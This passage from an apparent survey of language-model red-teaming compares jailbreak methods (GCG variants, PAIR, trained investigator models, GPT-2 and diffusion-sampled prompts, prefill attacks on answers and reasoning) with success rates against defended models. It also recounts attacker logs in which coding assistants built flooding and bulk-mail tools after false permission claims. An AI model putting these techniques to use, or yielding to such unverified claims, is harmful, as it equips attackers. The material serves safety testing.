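A search that changes one token at a time can reach a *local minimum*, a suffix that no single swap improves even though changing two tokens together would. GCG can leave a local minimum only because it accepts the best suffix in each batch even when that suffix is worse than the current one, and it may return immediately.

This can happen without safety training. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used GCG for a harmless purpose, to find text that most strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B. The starting prompt strongly affected whether GCG found a good prompt, and prompts optimised side by side often ended with very different losses. The paper's own method starts by building several groups of prompts one token at a time, then stops the groups from competing so that one early success doesn't displace the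 rest.

Jia and colleagues studied the choice of starting suffix in attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They ran a 1,000-step search on a request they expected to be easy, then started the searches for the other requests from the resulting suffix. They also let the algorithm make several swaps in one step. It evaluates single swaps as usual and takes the seven with the lowest exact loss. It then builds combinations by applying the best swap, the best two, the best three and so on, computes the exact loss of each, and keeps the combination with the lowest loss.

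In the train-times example, swap E alone gives a loss of 1.61. If the effects of B and E added up, making both swaps would give a loss of 1.21 and a probability of 0.30. They may not add up, so the algorithm has to evaluate the combination.

The table gives the results when the researchers added each change to ordinary GCG separately, on 50 requests.

| Version | Success rate | Average steps | Total time |
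|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG | 54% | 510 | 38.3 hours |
| Several swaps per step | 72% | 418 | 31.9 hours |
| Start from a suffix for an easy request | 68% | 180 | 13.5 hours |

Starting from a better suffix saved the most time, and combining swaps gave the higher success rate. The 13.5 hours cover only 50 requests at 180 steps each, so they exclude the search that produced the starting suffix. That search would have taken about another hour and a half, but the saving is large even with it included.

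*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) argues that evaluating combinations takes extra time, and instead uses the gradient to choose several positions to change at once. However, Jia and colleagues found that the extra time was small. A step took 5.50 seconds with combinations and 5.41 without.

I-GCG, which combines both changes with an altered target, succeeded on 100% of requests in an average of 55 steps. The researchers also compared it with a random search that uses no gradients. Both methods succeeded on every request when they started from a suffix that had worked elsewhere. From an uninformed start, I-GCG succeeded on 82% of requests and random search on 50%. A good start can therefore make up for having no gradient, at least on this model. The 32-point gap doesn't measure the value of gradients alone, because I-GCG also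 altered the target and combined swaps.

Another way out of a local minimum is to accept worse suffixes on purpose. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, borrowed this idea from simulated annealing, an older optimisation method. Their version draws tokens for the lists at random, favouring those with better gradients, and sometimes moves to a suffix that is not the best in its batch. On Llama-3.2-1B, the share of replies without a refusal phrase rose from 68.7% to 73.6%, a gain roughly as large as the variation between repeated runs. The success rate measured by a judge model that read the replies did not change by more than the margin of error. More randomness made both figures worse. The experiments were preliminary and covered few settings, but they give no reason to think that random moves help as much as a better starting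 point.

### Many short runs or one long one

If the starting point matters this much, a tester might do better to start several searches than to continue one for longer. Xiao and colleagues tested this with universal suffixes. They replaced a single 500-step run with ten separate 30-step runs, then chose four of the resulting suffixes and continued each for 50 steps, which kept the total at 500. They optimised on 20 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested on 200, and the success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%.

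Part of this gain comes from a different rule for choosing between suffixes. Ordinary GCG compares them by average loss. To keep easy requests from dominating the total, Xiao and colleagues first discarded suffixes that brought too few requests below a set loss, then ranked the rest by a mixture of the average loss over all requests and the average over the hardest half. Success was 55.0% when they used the new rule only to decide which runs to continue, and 65.2% when they used it only to pick the final suffix. Neither variant used the ordinary rule for both decisions, so these figures don't show how much the short runs contribute by themselves.

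The researchers also varied the number of starts while keeping the total at 500 steps. Several starts generally led to more success on other models than one did. Ten was often the best number, and using more left fewer steps for continuing the promising suffixes.

Search time fell from 471 to 195 minutes. Both searches made 500 updates with the same batch size, so the number of steps can't explain the reduction. In an unusual set-up, the optimised string came before the request, and a fixed instruction after it specified how the model should begin its answer. All the methods had the same help, so their rates can be compared with each other, but they don't measure how well a suffix works alone.

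On a second model, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, the same changes raised GCG's success rate from 70.5% to 81.0% and I-GCG's from 23.5% to 78.5%. They raised the success rate of a third method, GJO, only from 71.5% to 72.5%. According to the caption, the standard deviations for these results are placeholders, so that last gain could easily be noise.

I-GCG's starting figure on Llama-2 was only 29.8% in this set-up, lower than ordinary GCG's, although it had reached 100% in the tests by Jia and colleagues. Jia and colleagues had searched for a separate suffix for each request, while Xiao and colleagues searched for one suffix for all of them. A change to the optimiser that improves results on one of these tasks may not improve them on the other.

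### Where to put the tokens

GCG optimises a suffix by convention, following Zou and colleagues, but the algorithm works just as well on tokens elsewhere in the prompt. Two groups tested other positions in 2026.

*SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong et al., 2026) took 50 harmful requests and, for each one, inserted five tokens into every possible gap, from before the first token to after the last. It ran 100 steps of GCG on Llama-2-7B for each gap. The end of the request never gave the lowest loss. This suggests that the end is a worse place than average for a short search, but not that it is much worse, because the end is only one of many gaps. If each request had 13 gaps, all equally likely to give the lowest loss, the end would do so for about four of the 50 requests on average, and for none of them in about 2% of such experiments.

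Searching every gap takes too long, so the researchers placed a token in each gap, ran the model once and measured its attention to each of these tokens just before it started its answer. They then distributed 20 tokens among the gaps, with more where attention was higher, and ran GCG as usual.

| Target model | Suffix | Tokens spread over gaps | Average steps, suffix | Average steps, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
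| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 80% | 138 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13B | 58% | 78% | 142 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 82% | 79 | 19 |
| Vicuna-7B | 80% | 86% | 23 | 24 |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 86% | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 68% | 68% | 29 | 31 |

The gains are large on the three Llama models, where the suffix search was slow, and small or absent on the others, where successful searches already took fewer than 30 steps. Much of the Llama models' apparent robustness therefore came from the difficulty of searching at one particular place.

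*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) made a simpler comparison. It kept the optimised tokens together and put them either before or after the request, using 100 requests and five models.

| Target model | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |

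Neither position is best for every model. On Qwen, moving the tokens to the front helped, but in the other study, spreading them over the request did not. Eddoubi and colleagues also tried each finished string in the position it was not optimised for, and counted a success if either position worked. For strings optimised as prefixes on Vicuna, this raised the success rate from 83% to 99%. Some of that increase comes from having a second attempt, but the attempt takes only one more query per request, which is very little work compared with a search.

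Jeong and colleagues found that the loss was lower where the model attended more to the inserted tokens. But Eddoubi and colleagues found that in successful prefix attacks on Llama-2, most layers attended more to the request than to the optimised tokens. Attention may therefore be a useful guide for short insertions on one model but not a general measure of where a prompt is weak. A tester with enough compute can run the search at both ends of the prompt instead of relying on attention.

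### Whether larger models are harder to attack

Tan and colleagues ran GCG on three models and found that it succeeded less often on the larger ones. A judge model accepted 62.6% of attacks on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that larger models have a more irregular loss, which makes low points harder to find.

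The experiment can't separate the effect of model size from other differences between the models. The three models come from three companies, with different safety training, and GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers, which makes the usual target less suitable. The search was also short, with 200 steps and a batch size of 100. This gave each run 20,000 evaluations, about 8% of the original number. If a larger model needs a longer search, a fixed small budget will make it look more robust than it is.

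Success also depended on the kind of request. On requests to write harmful code, the success rate was 66.1% and 63.4% on the two smaller models and 12.3% on GPT-OSS-20B, which was three times as high as before. The rates on the two smaller models were then nearly equal, even though one has twice as many parameters as the other.

The Llama-2 results from Jeong and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of model size, because the models belong to one family. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 52% of requests to the 7-billion-parameter model and 58% to the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference of three requests out of 50. With AttnGCG, a variant that also steers the model's attention, success fell from 42% on the smaller model to 20% on the larger one. Nearly doubling the size therefore had no consistent effect, but this range is small compared with that of Tan and colleagues, whose largest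 model was 40 times the size of their smallest. Learning more would require attacking several sizes of the same model and continuing each search until further steps stopped helping.

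## Searching for prompts in ordinary language

A tester without access to the target model's weights can start by asking for the behaviour directly. Zou and colleagues sent 388 plainly worded harmful requests to five commercial models of 2023. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of them and GPT-3.5 with 1.8%, while Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 complied with none. Adding an instruction to begin the reply with "Sure, here's", the kind of affirmative opening that GCG optimises suffixes to produce, raised GPT-4's rate to 13.1% and GPT-3.5's to 5.7%. The other three models still complied with none. On Pythia-12B, an open model, the same instruction worked almost every time. Such baselines take minutes to measure, and a more elaborate search is worth running only if it beats them.

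### Rewording the request

The GCG suffixes failed on some of the 388 requests to GPT-3.5, and on about 50 of them every suffix failed. One of the researchers then reworded the readable part of the failed prompts, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them worked. Asking for a tutorial instead of instructions was often enough. This shows that a failed suffix search on one wording of a request is weak evidence about other wordings. It doesn't show what rewording would have achieved alone, because the suffixes stayed in place.

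Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, tested rewording without any suffix. They had GPT-4o write 1,000 paraphrases of each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. They compared these with 1,000 questions per request from their own method, ReG-QA. In ReG-QA, a model without safety training first writes answers to the request. For each answer that a judge rates as harmful, GPT-4o then writes ten questions that the answer would fit. None of the instructions mention getting past a refusal.

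The streaming service's chat model must not reveal how a film ends. A paraphrase of "Who is the murderer?" might be "Which character committed the crime?" An unrestricted model might answer by mentioning the gardener, a pair of shears and the greenhouse. Working back from that answer could produce a question such as "Why did the gardener hide the shears in the greenhouse?" This question assumes the secret is already known and asks about a detail, so it looks less like a request to reveal the ending.

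The table shows the percentage of the 100 requests on which each approach succeeded. For the plain request, the columns show results from one answer and from 100 random answers. For the rewordings, they show the percentage of requests with at least one, or at least ten, successful versions out of 1,000.

| Target model | Plain, 1 answer | Plain, 100 answers | Paraphrases, at least 1 | ReG-QA, at least 1 | Paraphrases, at least 10 | ReG-QA, at least 10 |
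|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 3 | 67 | 89 | 38 | 68 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 2 | 53 | 91 | 24 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 3 | 68 | 89 | 33 | 68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29 | 40 | 92 | 99 | 84 | 89 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11 | 50 | 88 | 96 | 80 | 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 70 | 91 | 97 | 90 | 79 |

GPT-4o, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 refused every plain request, and asking 100 times hardly helped. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that these models had seen the JailbreakBench requests in training. If so, testing with the published wording partly measures whether the developer trained on it, and paraphrased requests would give a more accurate result.

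Most individual rewordings still failed. On GPT-4o, an average of 22 in 1,000 paraphrases worked, compared with 36 in 1,000 questions written from answers. The successful paraphrases were also concentrated on fewer requests. Paraphrases did better on Mistral 7B, with 357 successes per request against 95 for the questions. When a model nearly complies with the plain request, a small change in wording is enough, and moving further from the original makes success less likely.

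ReG-QA still succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 41% for paraphrasing, under a stricter test that counted a prompt only if it worked in at least three of four random answers. However, the judge scored each reply against the new question, not the original request. The gardener question could count as a success even if the reply only discussed greenhouses in a way the judge flagged. As a partial check, the researchers measured how similar in meaning each question was to the original request. When they kept only fairly similar questions, the success rate on GPT-3.5 was still close to 80%, but it fell as they required more similarity.

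GPT-4o refused the harmful requests but readily wrote questions for harmful answers. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that training a model not to answer such questions doesn't teach it not to ask them. In a talk on the same work, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli (2025) described getting similar questions from a model trained on text in reverse order, which can work backwards from an answer to its question. Addepalli also argued that most jailbreak tests measure misuse by hostile users and reveal little about mistakes that affect everyone else. Natural wording only partly addresses this limitation, because all the questions in this experiment were derived from harmful requests.

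### Letting a model revise the prompt

Rewording at random ignores the target model's replies. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses them. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, set up a loop between two chat models, one of which acts as the attacker:

1. The attacker model reads a description of the behaviour and writes a prompt.
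2. The target model replies to that prompt alone, without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. A judge decides whether the reply shows the behaviour.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, assesses whether the latest attempt improved on earlier ones, and writes another.

The attacker's instructions come in three versions: one suggests logical argument, one appeals to authority, and one role-play. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations per behaviour and stopped each after three rounds, for at most 90 queries. They found that starting many conversations generally worked better than prolonging a few, much as several short GCG runs can work better than one long run.

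With Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 behaviours against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. Successful searches against these models took between 10 and 33 queries on average. PAIR's success rate was only 4% against Llama-2, 3% against Claude 1 and 0% against Claude 2. Ten popular templates written by people averaged 3% against GPT-4, but each template was tried only once per behaviour, so the gap exaggerates the benefit of revising prompts.

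The judge's errors matter more in a search than in a single test, because the search stops at the first reply the judge accepts. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of harmless replies at random, a search of 90 queries would end in a false success about 60% of the time. Chao and colleagues therefore chose Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text. In a test on 100 labelled examples, it wrongly accepted 7% of harmless replies, which tied for the second-lowest rate among the six judges they compared, but it missed 47% of real successes. The near-zero results on the Claude models suggest that it rarely mistook a plain refusal for compliance.

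PAIR sends each prompt to the target model in a new conversation, whereas a person can build on the target's earlier replies. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) gives success rates for single prompts and for longer conversations on 15 closed models from five companies. Single prompts succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model, and conversations of several turns between 7.9% and 88.3%. The models also ranked differently in the two tests, so a tester can't use single-prompt results to predict which model will be most resistant in a conversation.

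### Training an investigator model

PAIR starts each search from scratch. An investigator model does most of its searching during training. A tester can then give it a new behaviour and sample prompts from it. Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1 8B both as the base for their investigator and as the target model.

Let p be the target model and q the investigator, which writes a prompt x for a desired output y. Training aims to maximise

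L = E[log p(y | x)] + β₁ E[−log q(x | y)] − β₂ E[−log p(x)],

where the averages run over desired outputs and over the prompts the investigator writes for them. Each term stands for one property of a good set of prompts:

- The reward, log p(y | x), is the negative of the loss that GCG minimises.
- The entropy, E[−log q(x | y)], is high when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts for the same output. Without this term, it could write one successful prompt forever.
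- The fluency penalty, E[−log p(x)], is high when the target model finds the prompts improbable as text, as it does with gibberish.

The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much diversity and fluency count against success. When both equal 1, the objective has a neat solution. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y), so the three terms add up to

L = E[log p(y)] − E[KL(q(x | y) ‖ p(x | y))].

The first part doesn't depend on the investigator. KL measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero when they match. The ideal investigator therefore writes each prompt as often as it would precede y according to the target model's own probabilities. Suppose the model assigns "The quick brown fox jumps" four times the probability of an instruction to repeat "over the lazy dog", but the fox prompt is only half as likely to produce that ending. The ideal investigator would then write the fox prompt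 twice as often as the instruction, whereas a search for reward alone would always choose the instruction.

The researchers trained the investigator in stages, starting with fine-tuning. Finding a prompt that produces a given output is hard, so they ran the target model on existing prompts and trained the investigator to recover each prompt from its output. For one experiment, the prompts were a million passages of web text and the outputs were the target model's continuations. For chat models, they used real user messages and the target model's replies. An investigator trained this way usually gets the topic right, but its prompts often don't produce the exact output.

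In the next stage, preference training, the investigator writes several prompts for each desired output. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it to favour the prompts that give the output a higher probability under the target model. DPO also keeps the investigator close to its starting point, which indirectly rewards fluency and variety. In some runs, the investigator still ended up relying on repetition.

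The last stage, based on an optimisation method called Frank-Wolfe, repeats the preference training with a changed reward. In round i, a prompt scores

log p(y | x) − λ log q̄(x | y),

where q̄ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds and λ = β₁ − β₂. Suppose λ is 0.5, and a repetition prompt has a log probability of −0.2 for eliciting the output and −2 under q̄. Its score is 0.8. A prompt of an unfamiliar kind, with values of −0.9 and −6, scores 2.1, so training now favours it although it elicits the output less reliably. Each round starts again from the fine-tuned investigator, and the final system mixes the investigators from all rounds.

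Li and colleagues measured the effect on 4,096 continuations of web text. The elicitation scores in the table are log probabilities, so values closer to zero are better. The "best" column uses the best sampled prompt for each text.

| Investigator | Average elicitation score | Best elicitation score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (preference training) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
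| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

Preference training improved the average score but more than halved the entropy. In the next round, the penalty led the investigator to produce new kinds of prompt, such as tables of facts placed before the text, but made it considerably less reliable. Later rounds restored most of the lost reliability. The combined investigator has a worse average than preference training alone, but it scores best when the tester can try several prompts and keep one, because varied prompts rarely all fail on the same text. The investigator from the first round is the better choice for a tester who can try only one prompt per behaviour.

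On 50 harmful requests, the trade-off almost disappeared. Fine-tuning alone succeeded on 42%, preference training on 98% and the combined investigator on 98%, with entropies of 0.33, 0.30 and 2.08. These rates again take the best of 25 prompts. After too many rounds of preference training, the investigator's performance could drop sharply, and it began to write gibberish.

### Hallucinations and aberrant behaviours

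For behaviours described by a rubric, Li and colleagues use one model to write a reply that would satisfy the rubric and another to write a prompt that would produce that reply. In an early test, training in two steps improved on fine-tuning, but preference training directly on the judge's verdicts did not.

They tried this on 3,600 rubrics about popular misconceptions, taken from wrong answers in the TruthfulQA question set, and on 3,804 descriptions of symptoms from a psychiatric manual. A prompt for a symptom succeeds if the model's reply suggests that the model has it, such as intrusive thoughts or a compulsion to pick at its skin. The combined investigator elicited 85% of the misconceptions and 81% of the symptoms.

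Both rates count a behaviour as elicited if any of 25 prompts worked. If all prompts were equally good and succeeded independently, a success rate of about 7% per prompt would give 85%. Pooling 75 prompts from three rounds raised the rate for hallucinations to 93%. Fine-tuning alone had reached 82% and 76%, so most of the success came from using an investigator that writes relevant prompts and trying 25 of them. Preference training made a much larger difference for exact harmful strings, raising the rate from 2.6% to 98.8%. The published examples of those prompts all contain the string and an instruction to repeat it.

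The examples of elicited hallucinations vary in how much they reveal. One prompt asks which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke a bull, and the target model replies that the cape's colour helps. An ordinary user could ask this and be misinformed. In another, the speaker describes turning into a vampire after a bite, and the target model explains that an enzyme in the vampire's saliva alters DNA. The judge counted this as support for the claim that vampires exist, but the model may only have been continuing a story. The judge was also Llama-3.1 8B, the same model as the target, and the researchers saw some cases where an investigator exploited a judge's mistakes. A tester who uses rates based on such judgements should read a sample of the replies to separate fiction from false claims.

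### Searching token by token while keeping the text fluent

Some methods optimise individual tokens, as suffix search does, but also penalise unnatural text. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) uses a search similar to GCG's, but a language model proposes the new tokens so that they fit their surroundings. The search can also insert and delete tokens as well as swap them. It aims for fixed text only in the first few tokens of the reply. After that, it tries to make the target model's predictions or internal activations match those of a copy fine-tuned to comply, which makes the target less likely to agree and then refuse.

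The fluency penalty is the average log loss of the prompt's tokens, which is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity. Minimising it produced text that was predictable to a language model but that a person would not call fluent. Some prompts repeated one token dozens of times, because each repetition makes another more likely. Others were nonsense to which the target model happened to assign a high probability. One of these had a perplexity of 17.6, lower than that of many of the successful attacks.

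Thompson and Sklar countered this by averaging the penalty over several models, which rarely share the same odd biases, and by penalising repetition. A token that occurs n times adds a further penalty proportional to (n − 1)^1.5, so using a token five times adds eight times as much as using it twice. This also penalises ordinary words such as "the", a flaw the researchers acknowledge.

Their best-known result is a 96% success rate on the 520 requests of AdvBench, against Llama-2-7B, with an average prompt perplexity of 33. But they left out the repetition penalty and the averaging over models there, and the prompts often repeat tokens. With all the penalties, they optimised one universal prompt on ten requests and three models. It succeeded on 88% to 90% of other requests to the same models, with a perplexity between 106 and 124.

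That prompt consists of a long, rambling passage before the request and a jumble of formatting instructions after it. Removing the passage reduced success on Llama-2 from 90% to 43%, while removing the instructions instead reduced it to 1%. The passage, which reads most like prose, therefore did little by itself. A prompt can have low perplexity overall even when its success depends heavily on a short, strange section.

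### Sampling fluent prompts

A tester can also avoid optimisation and sample many fluent prompts until one works. If each sample has a probability α of succeeding, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − α)^N.

If each sampled prompt has a probability α = 2% of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% with 50 samples and 98% with 200. Such a method needs a source of prompts for which α isn't too small.

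*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes LIAR, a method that uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019 without safety training. LIAR has GPT-2 continue the harmful request for up to 30 tokens, then sends the result to the target model. LIAR needs no training or gradients, and GPT-2 can write more than 10,000 continuations in the 15 minutes that one GCG search took. The table gives averages over six target models.

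| Method | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Perplexity of suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 86.4% | – | – | 94,619 |
| AutoDAN | 80.9% | – | – | 117 |
| AdvPrompter | 46.0% | 73.4% | 87.0% | 28.9 |
| LIAR | 32.7% | 60.0% | 79.5% | 2.1 |

AutoDAN evolves prompts with a penalty on perplexity, and AdvPrompter trains a model to write suffixes. Success on the first attempt falls as the text becomes more predictable, but further attempts make up much of the difference. LIAR's success rate was 60% after ten attempts, but would have been 98% if all requests were equally hard and all attempts independent. Some requests must therefore be much harder than others, and drawing more samples from the same source helps little with those.

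Beetham and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if about the first 30 tokens of the reply contained no refusal phrases. This can count harmless replies as successes, especially with LIAR, since a continuation may turn the request into a different one. On Vicuna-7B, LIAR's success rate after 100 attempts was 96% with replies of 32 tokens and 88% with replies of 150. On the much newer GPT-4.1, it was 37%.

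When GPT-2 continues a request, it has no information about the reply the tester wants. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes a way to write prompts to fit a chosen reply, using a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with a sequence of masked or random tokens and fills them in over many steps, in any position rather than from left to right. It normally receives a prompt and fills in the reply, but the attack, called Inpainting, gives it the desired reply and has it fill in the prompt. At every step, the model predicts the whole sequence and the software overwrites the reply part with the desired text, until the prompt is complete.

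The resulting prompts are samples from the diffusion model's p(x | y), the same kind of distribution that an ideal investigator would learn, but sampling them requires no special training and no contact with the target model. The approach relies on different language models having learned from similar text, so that they broadly associate the same prompts with the same replies.

The next table compares attacks on three ordinary models and on three versions of Llama 3 8B trained further to resist them. Best-of-N tries many random variants of a request. Inpainting counts as successful if any of its sampled prompts works.

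| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 Mini | 97% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT | 20% | 14% | 6% | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 8% | 7% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 1% | 1% | 2% | 88% |

Inpainting has no advantage over random variants on the ordinary models, but it succeeds on the defended ones, where GCG and PAIR mostly fail. A low success rate for GCG on a defended model is therefore poor evidence that the model would refuse the same request in fluent language.

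### What fluency costs

In a token-by-token search, a stronger fluency penalty weakens the attack if nothing else changes. Thompson and Sklar found this with their own method. They also list a 37% success rate on Llama-2 for ASETF, which translates GCG suffixes into fluent text, compared with 56% for GCG itself. The figures come from different papers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Boreiko and colleagues' filter, which only excludes rare pairs of tokens, lowered GCG's success rate by four percentage points.

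A tester can often make prompts both effective and fluent by using more computation. FLRT took about 15 minutes on an H100 processor to produce each prompt for a single request. Most attacks succeeded long before the search ended, and the remaining time went into making the text more fluent. Longer prompts also helped, because they leave the search more room to satisfy both goals. LIAR instead requires extra queries to the target model, which can matter more than computing time if the provider limits queries or watches for repeated attempts.

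Fluency can also improve results when the model has a defence. Addepalli and colleagues tried three defences on GPT-3.5. One removes words that aren't in a dictionary, another substitutes synonyms, and the third, SmoothLLM, makes random changes to the prompt and checks whether the attack still works.

| Attack | No defence | Dictionary words only | Synonyms | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 47% | 9% | 15% | 0% |
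| PAIR | 71% | 18% | 21% | 5% |
| ReG-QA | 95% | 88% | 84% | 82% |

PAIR's prompts are also in ordinary language, yet they lost most of their success, so fluency doesn't fully explain the result. An elaborate scenario may depend more on its exact wording than a short question, which still works after a word or two is replaced with a synonym. ReG-QA also produced over 100 successful prompts per request on this model, so some could fail under a defence while others still worked.

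### What attackers type

Records from actual attackers show much simpler methods than any of these. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's threat intelligence group Talos, analyses prompt logs from people who used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini for malicious work. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied.

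Users often said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack, or described the task as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay people to find flaws. Some wrote blanket permission into the files a coding assistant reads at the start of each session. Others split a project into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions. One group built a platform that replaced openly malicious verbs with neutral ones, so models rarely refused its requests.

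One user asked for tools to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test a home network's defences. The model agreed after a few questions about the targets. It began to object when the user later mentioned Android televisions, nearly 2,000 of which the user seemed to control, but it had already supplied the basic tools. Another user was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model first called the plan close to phishing, but withdrew its objection when the user claimed that the recipients were former members of the user's own website. It also suggested an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted the claim.

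These logs are more direct evidence than a benchmark that this approach can work, because real attackers used it to obtain working tools. They are less useful for estimating how often it works, because people who leave their logs exposed may be less careful than other attackers, and Cisco Talos describes the success of simple claims in words such as "most" instead of giving a rate that a tester could compare with other results.

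Benchmark requests are usually harmful whoever makes them, but a security professional may legitimately ask for many of the things in these logs, and the model could not check who was asking. A tester who wants to know how a coding assistant would respond to users like these should include false claims of permission, spread over several turns, and also measure how often the model refuses people whose claims are true.

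## Starting the model's answer or reasoning for it

A suffix search may evaluate hundreds of thousands of strings to make an affirmative opening likely. A tester who can write the start of the model's answer can supply that opening directly. If x is the request and z is a response prefix of k tokens, the model's output begins at token k + 1, which is sampled from p(· | x, z).

The tester could ask the streaming service's model "Who is the murderer?", start its answer with "The murderer is" and see whether the model supplies the name. This test requires only one reply from the model and doesn't use gradients.

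### A cheap comparison for a suffix search

A suffix search aimed at an opening makes that opening more likely, but doesn't necessarily make the behaviour more likely to follow it. A prefix guarantees the opening, so its success rate directly measures how often the behaviour follows. If the model names the murderer in only 10% of the replies that start with the prefix, a suffix that produces the same opening every time probably won't do much better. The results can still differ, because the suffix stays in the prompt and may affect the rest of the reply.

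In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 kinds of prefix, with five versions of each, on 179 requests that mainly concerned weapons of mass destruction. As a control, they also sent each request 115 times without a prefix, to match the number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests in the control, which left little room for prefixes to raise the rate. Most of the other large models they highlight refused far more often without a prefix, but when all the prefixes were tried, the success rate approached 100% on nearly every model. The lowest rate was 75%, for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models in the same family were generally no more resistant.

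The wording of the prefix made a large difference. Averaged over six models, a general offer to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, an offer that named the request on 47.1%, and the best kind of prefix on 73.7%. A request counted as a success if any of the five versions worked. A tester who tried only "Sure, I can help you with that" could easily conclude that a model was robust when a different prefix would have worked.

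Whether a closed model accepts a prefix depends on the provider. Qi, Panda and colleagues noted in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that Anthropic then offered the option for Claude. Struppek and colleagues mention several providers that support it.

A prefix also adds text to the reply that the model might never have written, so a judge who reads the whole reply may credit or blame the model for the tester's words. Struppek and colleagues avoided this by showing their two judge models only the request and the text after the prefix. They counted a reply as harmful only if both judges did.

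### Prefixes in the reasoning

Kim and colleagues aimed GCG at the start of the model's reasoning, where a reasoning prefix goes. Using the opening they targeted as the prefix shows what the model would have done if their search had fully succeeded. This can help to tell whether an attack failed because the search was weak or because the model recovered after the opening.

Struppek and colleagues found that when reasoning prefixes succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models, the harmful content typically appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. They counted these replies as successes because the reasoning contained organised instructions or working code. Under Kim and colleagues' scoring rule, many of these replies would have counted as successful defences, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

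GPT-OSS-120B was more resistant to the general-purpose prefixes. With all of them placed in its reasoning, the attack succeeded on 25% of requests. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and started the final answer instead, it succeeded on at least 99%. A reasoning prefix modelled on the way GPT-OSS usually reasons succeeded on 92.2%. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, a similarly tailored prefix succeeded on 54.8% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the best general one. A low success rate with general prefixes therefore shows resistance only to those prefixes, and tailoring one to the model may take little work.

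Skipping the reasoning also made GPT-OSS-120B less capable. It normally solved 96.2% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. With empty reasoning and a prefix on the answer, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost every kind of prefix. The tailored reasoning prefix lowered it by only 4.8 points. A test that skips the reasoning may therefore understate how useful a model's help would be to an attacker.

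### Why a few words have so much effect

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the same words reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, so a model can appear safe merely because it has learned to start its replies that way.

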